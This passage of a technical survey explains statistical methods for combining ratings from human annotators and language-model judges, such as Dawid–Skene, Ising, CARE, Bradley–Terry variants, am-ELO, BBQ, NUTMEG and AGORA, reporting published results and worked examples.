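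Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared a larger set of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

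These percentages aren't values of ρ, because they count only questions that both models got wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong raters always agree. Kim and colleagues also used each company's most accurate model to mark the others, treating its answers as correct. This overrated weaker models, because wrong answers they shared with the marking model counted as correct, and underrated stronger ones. The leaderboards contain models from 2025 or earlier, but if accuracy and shared errors still rise together, newer panels may be no more diverse.

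### Models that allow for shared errors

One way to model dependence is to add a term for each pair of raters. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* does this with a model from the physics of magnets. If $v_j$ is 1 when judge *j* says yes and 0 otherwise, and *y* is the correct answer, the votes have probability

$$P(v\mid y)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}v_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}v_jv_k\Big)$$

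Each *h* sets how readily a judge says yes, and each *W* sets how strongly two judges tend to say yes together. If the *W* terms are the same whichever answer is correct, they cancel from the likelihood ratio, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If the *W* terms differ, the agreement between two judges is itself evidence about the answer.

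In the paper's three-judge example, judges 1 and 3 share training data and usually vote alike. When judge 1 votes no and the others vote yes, assuming independence gives "yes" a probability of 96.8%, even with the correct error rates for every judge. The exact probability is 3.8%. The example is extreme, since two of the three judges are usually wrong and this pattern of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight patterns, the rule that assumes independence is right 84% of the time and the exact rule 86%.

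The paper also proves that adding judges does not always close the gap. In one case, each judge is better than chance, but nearly the whole panel gives the wrong answer on a fixed share of positive items. A rule that assumes independence treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence and gets all of those items wrong. The exact rule labels them positive, because only positive items produce such strong agreement in either direction. But it requires knowing the dependence between judges, and the theorem does not cover the approximate EM algorithm that the paper uses to estimate it.

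In the experiments, six language models judged three kinds of item, and each method learned from unlabelled votes:

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same pairwise terms for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, separate pairwise terms | 90% | 79% | 68% |

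Allowing for dependence between the judges' errors helped more than weighting the judges did. The most flexible version of the model has 42 parameters for six judges, plus one for the share of positive items, and here it was fitted to at least 1,000 items.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, instead look for hidden causes that affect many judges, such as a preference for long answers. For numerical scores, CARE splits the inverse covariance matrix of the judges' scores into two parts. One has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. The other represents a few hidden factors that influence many judges, one of which should be quality.

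The scores don't show which factor is quality, so CARE assumes it is the one behind the strongest shared variation. When that assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly. If most of the judges liked long answers more than good ones, CARE's default would mistake length for quality, and choosing the factor with the most even effect might lead to the same error.

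CARE had the lowest error on all six sets of numerical scores. The headline reduction of 26.8% is relative to majority voting, and on the same data the reduction relative to the best competing method was 8%. On classification and preference data, the accuracies were:

| Data set | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 52% | 55% | 58% | 56% |
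| CivilComments | 69% | 74% | 78% | 75% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70% | 55% | 69% | 78% |
| PKU-SAFER | 70% | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| SHP | 63% | 61% | 54% | 70% |
| Summarize | 60% | 71% | 70% | 81% |

CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, did worse than majority voting on three of these sets. CARE-Tensor, designed for yes-or-no answers and preferences, beat majority voting on all six. Dawid–Skene fell 15 points below majority voting on both PKU sets. We would expect this if it had given extra weight to a group of similar judges, but the accuracies alone can't confirm it. In other tests, where *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) used CARE as a baseline, CARE did slightly better than plain averaging but slightly worse than Dawid–Skene.

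Zhao and colleagues also tested a case close to a shared error, in which certain short phrases lead language models to accept wrong answers. With the phrase "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted 67% of the wrong answers and CARE-Tensor accepted none. With some other phrases, CARE-Tensor still accepted more than 40%.

### What a prior can and cannot repair

A model with two hidden causes can perfectly describe the votes of the three near-copies and of B and C. One cause is the correct answer, which B and C each match 80% of the time, and the other is the base model's verdict. But we can swap the labels and treat the base model's verdict as the correct answer. The near-copies then become three independent raters who are each right 95% of the time, while B and C now share a source and are each right only 62% of the time. Every pattern of votes has exactly the same probability under both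 descriptions, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which is correct.

A prior on each rater's reliability can make this worse. Separate Beta(2, 1) priors favour the wrong description by 1.6 to 1, because that description makes three of the five raters look excellent. A very firm prior that all raters are equally good would bring back majority voting, which gains only two points here.

A prior can help if it includes information about where the raters come from. If we know that three of them share a base model, we can set the prior so that they are likely to share errors too. We can also include a 1% chance of a shared fault, which stops confidence from growing without limit. But the votes are only weak evidence of whether 1% is right, because unusually many unanimous verdicts could also mean that many items were easy.

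A few gold items can be enough to choose between the two descriptions. On 19% of replies, all three near-copies disagree with both B and C. B and C have an 87% chance of being right about such a reply under the correct description, but only 0.03% under the swapped one. A single checked reply of this kind on which B and C are right is therefore almost conclusive evidence for the correct description.

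Developers who send only split votes to experts will never find an error that all the raters share, so experts also have to check replies on which the raters agreed. If experts check 300 randomly chosen unanimous passes and find no bad replies, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unanimous passes are wrong.

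## Pairwise preferences and differences of taste

Experts can check whether a reply cites a real court case, but many other qualities have no such test. Developers therefore often show a rater two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. Most people find this easier than choosing a score, and a rater can't be lenient when they have to choose one of the two replies.

The standard model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each system *i* a score $s_i$ and assumes that

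$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The win rate depends only on the gap between two systems' scores. A system wins 73% of comparisons when it is one unit ahead and 88% when it is two units ahead.

This version assumes that all raters are equally reliable. To drop that assumption, we can give each rater *r* a reliability $\gamma_r$ that scales the gap:

$$P(r\text{ prefers }i\text{ to }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_r(s_i-s_j)}}$$

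The log-odds that a rater picks the better system are $\gamma_r$ times the gap between the two systems. A rater with $\gamma_r=0$ guesses. A rater with a large $\gamma_r$ nearly always picks the better system, even when the two are close, and a rater with a negative $\gamma_r$ tends to pick the worse one. This is the same log-odds weight as for pass-or-fail votes, except that it also depends on the gap.

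### How reliability changes the ranking of two systems

Suppose a careful rater and a careless one have both compared a strong system with a weak one many times. The careful rater picked the strong system 88% of the time and the careless rater 62%. If the gap between the systems is one unit, the raters' reliabilities are 2 and 0.5.

Both raters now compare two new systems, X and Y. The careful rater prefers X in 7 comparisons out of 10, and the careless rater prefers Y in 13 out of 20. If every vote counts equally, Y wins 16 to 14. With known reliabilities, the maximum likelihood estimate weights each vote by its rater's $\gamma$ and ranks the system with the larger total first. X then has 2 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 17.5 and Y has 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 13 = 12.5, so X ranks first.

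Ignoring reliability can also produce the wrong order when different raters judge different systems. Suppose X is one unit better than a reference system and Y is two units better. If only the careful rater compares X with the reference and only the careless rater compares Y with it, X wins 88% of its comparisons and Y wins 73%. The ordinary model then ranks X above Y, and more comparisons of the same kind narrow its error bars without correcting the order.

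Assigning raters to pairs at random preserves the order of the scores but not the size of the gaps between them. If the two raters split every pair equally, a one-unit gap produces a 75% win rate and a two-unit gap an 86% win rate. The ordinary model would estimate these gaps as 1.11 and 1.79, so the second would no longer be twice the first. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, simulated random assignment with judges of varying reliability. As the number of comparisons grew, the ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less often. The intervals from the model with a $\gamma$ for each judge were shorter and still contained the true scores close to 95% of the time.

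### Unbeaten systems, perfect raters and reversed rankings

Suppose X has beaten the reference system 4–0 and Y has beaten it 36–4. The maximum likelihood estimate puts Y 2.20 units above the reference but ranks X first, infinitely far above it, because raising X's score always makes four straight wins more probable. Ford proved in 1957 that the estimates are finite only if, however we divide the systems into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

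*Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) examines which priors solve this problem. A flat prior on the scores doesn't solve it, because the most probable scores are then the maximum likelihood estimates, including any that are infinite. For two systems, a Beta prior on the win probability solves it. The most probable gap between their scores then follows the same formula as a rater's Bayesian weight, with wins and losses in place of correct and incorrect answers. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), X is 1.61 units above the reference and Y is 2.00 units above it, so the prior reverses their ranking.

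With more than two systems, Whelan looks for priors that treat all systems alike, treat wins and losses symmetrically, and have a finite total probability. Adding another system also shouldn't change what the prior implies about the others. Independent normal distributions on the scores meet all these conditions.

A rater whose choices all agree with the fitted ranking gets an infinite $\gamma$, just as a perfect record on gold items gave a rater an infinite plug-in weight. If all the choices disagree with the ranking, the estimate is minus infinity. Xu and colleagues require the logarithms of the reliabilities to sum to zero, but this only fixes the scale. Their proofs avoid infinite values by assuming that the parameters are bounded.

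A prior keeps the estimate of γ finite without setting a fixed limit on it. Suppose ln γ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rater compares systems that are one unit apart. After one choice that agrees with the ranking, the most probable γ is 1.3, and after ten such choices it is 3.3.

A ranking and its reverse also fit equally well, as do the mirror-image solutions of the Dawid–Skene model. Multiplying every score and every γ by −1 leaves all the products $\gamma_r(s_i-s_j)$ unchanged. Xu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by allowing only positive reliabilities. A prior can instead make negative values improbable. If each γ has a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and five raters all have γ = 1, the original ranking is about 22,000 times as probable as its mirror image.

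### am-ELO

On arena-style leaderboards, users compare two anonymous replies and vote. Many leaderboards rank models by Elo ratings, a chess system in which the winner of each game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. The final ratings depend on the order of the votes, even though that order carries no information about the models.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, fit all the votes at once by maximum likelihood, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the result. They then add an ability parameter for each annotator, which is equivalent to γ. They tested this on votes collected between April and June 2023 from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

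They fitted the model five times from random starting points, without any rule to fix the sign. Two runs produced one ranking and three produced its reverse. To prevent this, they require the abilities to add up to 1, on the assumption that most annotators answer responsibly. But this rule doesn't ensure that most abilities are positive, because one annotator with a large positive ability can outweigh several with small negative ones.

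They also dropped every annotator with fewer than 50 votes, because short records make the estimates unstable. This left 42 annotators and 4,321 votes from a set of 33,000. A prior would have wasted less data by giving an annotator with ten votes a small weight.

Adding annotator abilities slightly improved the predictions of votes, raising the AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) from 0.750 to 0.758, with a reported spread of about 0.007 on each figure. Elo ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, largely because Koala had many wins against weak models. am-ELO reversed their order, but so did maximum likelihood without abilities, so this change did not come from modeling annotators.

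Estimating annotators' abilities made more difference when Liu and colleagues corrupted some annotators' votes, for example by flipping every result. Rankings then changed only about 30% as much as they did under the methods that didn't estimate abilities, and nearly all the corrupted annotators had estimated abilities below zero.

### A Bayesian model with rater quality

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, describe reliability differently. In their model, BBQ, rater *r* makes an informed choice with probability $q_r$ and otherwise tosses a coin:

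$$P(r\text{ prefers }i\text{ to }j)=q_r\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}+\frac{1-q_r}{2},\qquad \lambda_i=e^{s_i}$$

A rater with *q* = 0.8 picks the worse system at least 10% of the time, however large the gap in quality between the two systems. Under the γ model, the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows. The *q* model therefore suits inattentive raters better, while the γ model suits raters who miss small differences.

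Reliability can't become infinite here, because *q* is at most 1, the value for an ordinary Bradley–Terry rater. There is also no mirror-image ranking, because *q* can't be negative. An unbeaten system would still get an infinite score without a prior. Aczel and colleagues give each λ a gamma prior with shape 5, which for two systems is the same as a Beta(5, 5) prior on the win probability. The prior on *q* is Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 0.83. They look for the most probable values with an EM algorithm, and since both parameters of the Beta prior exceed 1, no rater's *q* gets stuck at 0 or 1.

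They compared BBQ with two other models. Bayes-BT has the same prior on the systems but treats all raters alike. Crowd-BT, based on a 2013 model, estimates rater quality by gradient descent. To measure stability, they drew new samples of raters from each data set and checked how often each method found the same best system as it had on the full data. The table gives the results for the data sets on which the methods differed or the raters had been screened:

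| Data | Raters | Bayes-BT | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (HUMAINE) | 1,977 | 97.3% | 85.6% | 97.5% |
| Image compression (ConHa) | 40 | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| Image compression (IHQ), all raters | 112 | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| IHQ, screened raters only | 50 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| IHQ, unscreened raters only | 62 | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |

Screening raters with tests of colour vision and contrast made the choice of method almost irrelevant. On three other data sets, every method found the same best system in more than 98% of samples.

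These percentages measure whether a method repeats its own answer, not whether that answer is right. The unscreened IHQ ratings allow a better test, because raters were asked which image looked more like a reference image, and one of the candidates was the reference itself. Of the three methods, only BBQ ranked the reference first. This was also the only data set on which the methods disagreed about the best system.

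The improvement over Bayes-BT comes from modelling the raters, since both models have the same prior on the systems. The comparison with Crowd-BT can't isolate the effect of a prior either, because the two models define and fit reliability differently. Aczel and colleagues call Crowd-BT Bayesian in one place and non-Bayesian in another.

### A jury of language models without priors

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, apply the γ model to a jury of eight open-weight language models with up to 9 billion parameters each. Their method, BT-σ, divides the gap by a number $\sigma_k$ for each judge, so $1/\sigma_k$ is the judge's reliability. They estimate $\sigma_k$ by maximum likelihood, with no prior and no human labels.

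The judges report probabilities instead of choices. Because a judge may favour whichever reply comes first, Qian and colleagues ask about each pair in both orders and average the results. The probabilities also reduce the problem of infinite scores. If a judge gives one summary a 90% chance of being better than another, the best-fitting gap between their scores is finite even if the first summary wins every comparison.

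They tested the jury on 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles and on 6 replies in each of 60 conversations. The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100. The last row is the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, with whichever version of the Bradley–Terry model suited it better:

| Method | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
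| Bradley–Terry, all judges equal | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| BT-σ | 50.5 | 59.9 |
| Best single judge | 50.4 | 63.7 |

Fitting a common ranking helped more than weighting the judges. The weighted jury only matched the best judge on summaries and did worse than that judge on conversations, although identifying the best judge required human scores. BT-σ did slightly better than a version that used human scores to calibrate each judge.

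The estimated reliabilities seem to measure consistency more than accuracy. A judge is inconsistent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. On the summaries, a judge's estimated reliability, $1/\sigma_k$, had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely the judge formed such cycles, but 0.72 with how well it agreed with people. A judge that always prefers the longer summary would never form a cycle, even if people often disagreed with it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without ground truth, their method can't tell when a consistent majority is biased and a minority is correct.

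None of these three papers fits the same model with and without a prior, so the direct evidence that a prior can change a pairwise ranking is mathematical, as with the 4–0 and 36–4 records. How often this happens on real leaderboards is unknown. It should be rare when every system and every rater has hundreds of comparisons, and more common when a new system has just been added.

### When a rater has different values

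All these models assume one correct ranking, which raters judge with varying accuracy. Many preferences don't fit that assumption. Suppose raters compare a concise system with an equally accurate but more detailed one. Seven out of ten like concise replies, three like detailed ones, and each follows their own taste 90% of the time.

The concise system wins 66% of these comparisons, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates this figure correctly. If we add a reliability γ for each rater, the best fit gives the seven a positive γ and the three a negative γ of the same size. The model then treats the three as able to tell which system is better but usually choosing the other, so their votes for the detailed system count in favour of the concise one. If only positive reliabilities are allowed, the three get a reliability of zero and their votes have no effect on the estimate. In either case,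 the model estimates that a reliable rater prefers the concise system 90% of the time.

Liu and colleagues suggest that platforms warn or exclude annotators with low abilities and pay annotators in proportion to their abilities. This makes sense if low ability reflects carelessness, but if it reflects an unusual taste, a platform would be paying people to agree with the majority.

BBQ has the same tendency. Suppose a rater has *q* = 0.8 and, under the model, an informed rater has a 90% chance of choosing the favourite. The algorithm counts this rater's choice as 0.88 of an informed vote if it is for the favourite, but half that, 0.44, if it is for the other system.

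A prior on reliability changes how quickly this happens, but the model still assumes that the two groups can't both be right about what they like. With a firm prior that all raters are equally reliable, the three dissenters keep their full votes, and the concise system's share stays at 66%. With a weak prior, a long record of disagreement eventually removes their influence.

Assuming a single correct answer is harmless for tasks that have one. If seven raters believe that a proof is valid and three believe it isn't, they can't all be right, and gold items can show who is more reliable. The minority may be the better judges, as when two independent raters disagreed with three near-copies. So the problem is down-weighting people for disagreeing when nobody has checked whether they are wrong. Gold items can't prevent this for questions of taste, because whoever writes the answer key has to choose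 whose taste is correct.

### Separating taste from error

One response is to predict each person's judgement and let people decide how to weight the predictions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each annotator would label an item. The developer then decides who sits on a simulated jury, for example by reserving half the seats for members of the group a comment targets. This makes explicit the choice of whose views count, which majority voting makes by default. But a model trained on every annotator's labels also learns their mistakes and random answers.

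*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a Bayesian model meant to remove errors while keeping differences in taste. Each annotator must belong to a known group, and each item has one true label per group. An annotator either gives their group's label or "spams", which means answering out of habit without regard to the item. The model estimates each annotator's probability of spamming. A person who disagrees with the majority can therefore still count as reliable if others in the same group disagree with it too.

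Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. They split 150 annotators into a majority group (80%) and a minority group (20%), and each of 500 items received five labels. They varied how often the groups truly disagreed and how often annotators spammed. They compared NUTMEG with methods including majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model and Bayesian classifier combination.

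As true disagreement became more common, all the models that assumed a single correct answer became worse at recovering the minority's labels, whether or not they used priors. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of rater competence were also more accurate, correlating at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar Bayesian model that assumes one correct label per item.

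NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority, mainly because it had fewer minority labels to learn from. When a fifth of annotators belong to the minority and each item gets five labels at random, about a third of items get no minority label. In a second simulation, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but even fifteen were not enough when it made up 10%. Recruiting more people from the minority would therefore help more than collecting more labels from everyone.

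The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings better than those trained on labels from majority voting or MACE, or on the raw labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Much of the disagreement in the offensiveness examples that Ivey and colleagues read seemed to be about matters such as whether swearing in an encouraging comment is offensive, and people of the same age or gender can differ on these.

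Demographic groups are therefore an imperfect substitute for shared tastes. Within each group, NUTMEG still assumes one correct answer, so someone whose taste is unusual for their group looks like a spammer. Grouping people by how they label might work better, but Ivey and colleagues did not test this.

### Minorities who know something

Sometimes a minority disagrees because it is better informed, and the answer could be checked but hasn't been. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a method for such cases in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

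Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because Philadelphia is the largest city they know of in the state, and they expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to say yes. So "no" gets more votes than the group predicted.

To see why this works, suppose that 90% of raters accept a claim of this kind when it is true and 60% accept it when it is false but plausible. The raters know these two figures but aren't certain whether the claim is true, so each predicts that between 60% and 90% of raters will accept it. If the claim is false, only 60% accept it, which is below the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular even though most raters said yes.

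These raters are like the lenient graders whose 52–48 majority for a pass was evidence that the reply should fail. In that example, we had to know the graders' error rates. Here the raters' predictions of one another's answers provide the missing information, so the method can overrule a majority without gold items or a prior on reliability. It needs raters who can predict one another reasonably well, a minority that knows something the majority doesn't, and a question with a correct answer. If detailed replies are surprisingly popular, this shows only that people underestimated how many others like detailed replies.

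### What follows for training reward models

Developers often use pairwise preferences to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like a reply. They then train a language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The usual method fits Bradley–Terry scores to everyone's choices at once, so the reward model also relies on the assumption of a single ranking.

In the ten-rater example, the concise style gets a reward 0.66 higher than the detailed one if all the votes count equally, and 2.20 higher if the three dissenters are excluded as unreliable. Suppose the language model starts by using both styles equally often, and training includes the common penalty for moving away from this starting point. At a penalty weight of 1, the trained model writes concisely 66% of the time if all the votes count and 90% if the dissenters are excluded. At a weight of 0.25,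 the figures are 93% and 99.98%. So excluding the minority makes the trained model use their preferred style less often, but including them doesn't guarantee that it will use that style often.

The pooled votes also don't show how many different tastes the raters have. A 66% win rate could come from two groups with opposite preferences or from ten people who all slightly prefer concise replies. Developers can tell these cases apart only if they record who made each choice and collect several choices from each person.

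Asking raters to judge some pairs twice also helps. Someone who follows a stable taste 90% of the time will repeat their earlier choice 82% of the time, but someone who guesses will repeat it only half the time. A rater who often disagrees with others but seldom with themselves isn't careless, but may have a different taste or keep making the same mistake. Gold items on factual questions can help tell which.

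Developers can also ask separate questions about accuracy and style, then weight raters by their track record when combining the accuracy answers and fit separate rewards for different tastes in style. If they need a single reward for style, a strong prior that all raters are equally reliable is a safer default than weights learned from agreement, because it doesn't give raters less weight for having minority tastes.

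## Panels of language-model judges

Most of the methods described so far come from work on crowds of people who each rate a few of many items. A panel of language models may have only five members, but each can rate every item, so a judge that scores 1,600 summaries has a longer record than almost any human annotator. Few human ratings are available to check that record against. Topical-Chat, a standard set of conversations with human ratings, has 360 replies, and MT-Bench, a well-known test of chat assistants, has 80 prompts.

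A developer also can't assume that a judge's reliability on one task holds for another. Ahn compared the scores of 14 language models with human ratings on three tasks. GPT-5 ranked second in agreement with people on translations but sixth on conversations, although the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B ranked first on all three tasks.

With hundreds of ratings per judge, a prior will seldom change the estimate of each judge's consistency much. It can still determine the answers to questions that the ratings leave open, such as whether a judge is more lenient towards one system than another.

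### AGORA

Ahn's method, AGORA, is close to the model that V-Dem uses for its country experts. Each reply *i* has a hidden quality $\theta_i$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Judge *j* gives it a score of at least *k* with probability

$$P(y_{ij}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_j\theta_i-\beta_{j,k})}}$$

The thresholds $\beta_{j,k}$ describe how the judge uses the scale, and a lenient judge has low ones. The discrimination $\alpha_j$ is the judge's reliability. With a threshold of zero, a judge with α = 2 puts a reply that is one standard deviation better than average above the threshold 88% of the time, and a reply that is one standard deviation worse than average above it 12% of the time. With α = 0.3, the figures are 57% and 43%, so the score provides little information.

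As with V-Dem's experts, a judge's weight is roughly proportional to the square of its discrimination, but here the weight also depends on the reply being rated. A judge that gives every decent reply a 5 can't help separate good replies from excellent ones, but it may still help spot bad ones.

On a five-point scale, this model needs 5 parameters per judge, and a full confusion matrix needs 20. With 50 summaries, 86% of the cells in the judges' confusion matrices have fewer than five observations, compared with 25% with all 1,600.

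#### A prior that expects some useless judges

AGORA puts a *regularised horseshoe* prior on each discrimination:

$$\alpha_j\sim N^+\!\left(0,\;\frac{c^2\tau^2\lambda_j^2}{c^2+\tau^2\lambda_j^2}\right),\qquad \lambda_j,\ \tau\sim C^+(0,1)$$

Here $N^+$ is a normal distribution restricted to positive values, and $C^+$ is a half-Cauchy distribution, which peaks at zero and has a very heavy tail. The whole panel shares τ, while each judge has a separate λ. The prior pulls a judge's discrimination strongly towards zero when λ is small and very little when λ is large. The constant *c*, which Ahn sets to 5, limits how large any discrimination is likely to be under the prior. If τ is 1 and we ignore this limit, the strength of the pull, 1/(1 + λ²), has a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, whose U-shaped curve gives the prior its name.

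The horseshoe prior moves a judge with little evidence of skill towards having no influence, whereas partial pooling moves a rater with a short record towards the pool's average. The horseshoe suits a panel with a few useless members. If five judges are of similar quality, the panel's average skill would be a better guess for a judge with little evidence.

AGORA fits the model with EM. In each round, it computes a distribution for every reply's quality on a grid of 150 values, then updates each judge's discrimination and thresholds, and then τ and the λs. After twelve rounds, it converts each reply's mean quality back to the rating scale.

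AGORA puts a prior on the judges' reliabilities but uses only their most probable values, whereas it averages over the replies' qualities. In this respect it is a hybrid of the two approaches. With 50 replies, the reliability values are uncertain, and the distribution for each reply's quality does not account for that uncertainty.

#### Results

Ahn chose the main panel of five judges before fitting any method and measured how closely the ranking from the combined scores matched the human ranking. The table gives rank correlations for all items and for random subsets of 50. The trimmed mean drops each item's highest and lowest scores.

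| Items | Mean | Trimmed mean | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, all 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.538 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| SummEval, 50 | 0.526 | 0.545 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat, all 360 | 0.672 | 0.674 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat, 50 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| WMT22, all 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.418 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| WMT22, 50 | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

AGORA and Dawid–Skene are nearly tied on the full set of summaries. With 50 summaries, Dawid–Skene loses nearly all of its advantage over the plain mean, while AGORA keeps most of its own. But at that size, the trimmed mean, which needs no model, comes within 0.005 of AGORA.

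This panel also suits weighting unusually well. It combines one strong proprietary model with four open-weight models, which were the worst four of the 14 candidates on Topical-Chat and four of the worst five on SummEval. On 30 random panels with 50 items, AGORA averaged 0.518, 0.718 and 0.442 on the three tasks, compared with 0.510, 0.715 and 0.442 for the plain mean. Dawid–Skene did worse than the mean on all three, with 0.501, 0.703 and 0.423. Its full confusion matrices began to help on the summaries and conversations at around 100 items.

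Only part of AGORA's gain comes from weighting the judges. When Ahn gave all five judges the same discrimination but kept their separate thresholds, the score on 50 summaries rose from 0.526 to 0.540. Separate weights added another 0.010. More than half of the improvement on 50 summaries therefore came without treating any judge as better than another, but with all the items, most of it came from the weights.

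The choice of judges mattered more than the method of combining their ratings. A plain average of all 14 judges scored 0.572 on the summaries, while AGORA scored 0.556 with five judges. Gemma-4-31B alone scored 0.566, although a developer without human ratings couldn't have known that it was the best judge.

#### What the prior itself contributes

AGORA and Dawid–Skene differ in the prior, the number of parameters and the treatment of the scale. To isolate the effect of the prior, Ahn also fitted AGORA's model by maximum likelihood, with no prior on discrimination. In a second test, Ahn added two adversarial judges to the panel, each reversing the scores of an existing judge.

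| Prior on discrimination | SummEval | Topical-Chat | SummEval, two adversaries | Topical-Chat, two adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.697 | 0.527 | 0.663 |
| Horseshoe | 0.554 | 0.705 | 0.535 | 0.680 |

The prior adds 0.003 and 0.008 on the ordinary panel and about twice as much with the adversaries present. Even with the prior, the two adversaries lower the scores by 0.019 and 0.025. An adversary that reverses another judge's scores would be informative if the model could give it a negative discrimination, but AGORA allows only positive ones, so at best it can ignore the adversary's scores.

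Of the published tests described here, this is the cleanest test of a prior on LLM judges' reliability, and the effect is small. But Ahn ran it on the full sets, where each judge has 360 or 1,600 ratings and a prior should matter least. The corresponding figures for 50 items are missing, and they would show whether the prior explains AGORA's advantage on small sets.

#### Knowing when to weight

Ahn proposes a way to decide between weighting and averaging without human labels. The method calculates each judge's average correlation with the other judges, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. The result, δ, is zero if all judges have the same average correlation with the others. Across 60 random panels, AGORA's gain over the plain mean increased with δ (rank correlation 0.73 on summaries and 0.61 on conversations). When Ahn added up to eight judges who scored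 at random, the plain mean's performance on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

However, δ measures agreement, so it doesn't distinguish a bad judge from an independent one. The earlier panel of three near-copies and two better, unrelated raters has δ = 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 of AGORA's main panel on summaries. A developer relying on δ would therefore apply weights learned from agreement to the earlier panel, where they do worse than majority voting. A high δ is a reason to find out why the panel disagrees. If the dissenting judges produce nonsense, weighting will help, but if they are the only models from their families, someone should check a few of their disagreements with the majority before applying weights.

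### When a judge's scores can't rank two systems

Developers often want to rank systems rather than single replies. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) study when the judges' scores alone are enough to recover the true ranking, even with unlimited replies to score. They find that this depends on the number of score levels.

With pass-or-fail grading, let π be the share of a system's replies that deserve a pass. If the judge passes good replies with probability *t* and bad ones with probability *f*, the system's observed pass rate is

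$$f+(t-f)\,\pi$$

The observed pass rate rises with π whenever *t* is greater than *f*, so we can rank the systems by their observed pass rates without knowing how good the judge is. If *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4, systems with true rates of 70% and 60% get observed rates of 68% and 64%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 4 but keeps the order.

The argument requires *constancy*, meaning that the judge has the same *t* and *f* for every system. Vossler and colleagues prove that the ranking still holds if judges treat their own replies differently, provided there are at least two judges and four systems. Suppose systems A and B both serve as judges, and we ignore the scores they give themselves. A passes 50% of C's replies and 62% of D's, while B passes 60% and 68%, so eight points on B's scale equal twelve on A's. B passes 72% of A's replies, four points more than D's. Those four points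 equal six on A's scale, which puts A at 68% on that scale. If A passes 65% of B's replies, A is the better system.

With three levels, this breaks down. Suppose a judge scores two systems' replies from 1 to 3, with these results:

| System | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 16% | 28% | 56% | 2.40 |
| Y | 33% | 21% | 46% | 2.13 |

If the judge is perfect, X is better. But the judge might be generous to mediocre replies, with the following habits:

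| The reply deserves | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% | 80% |

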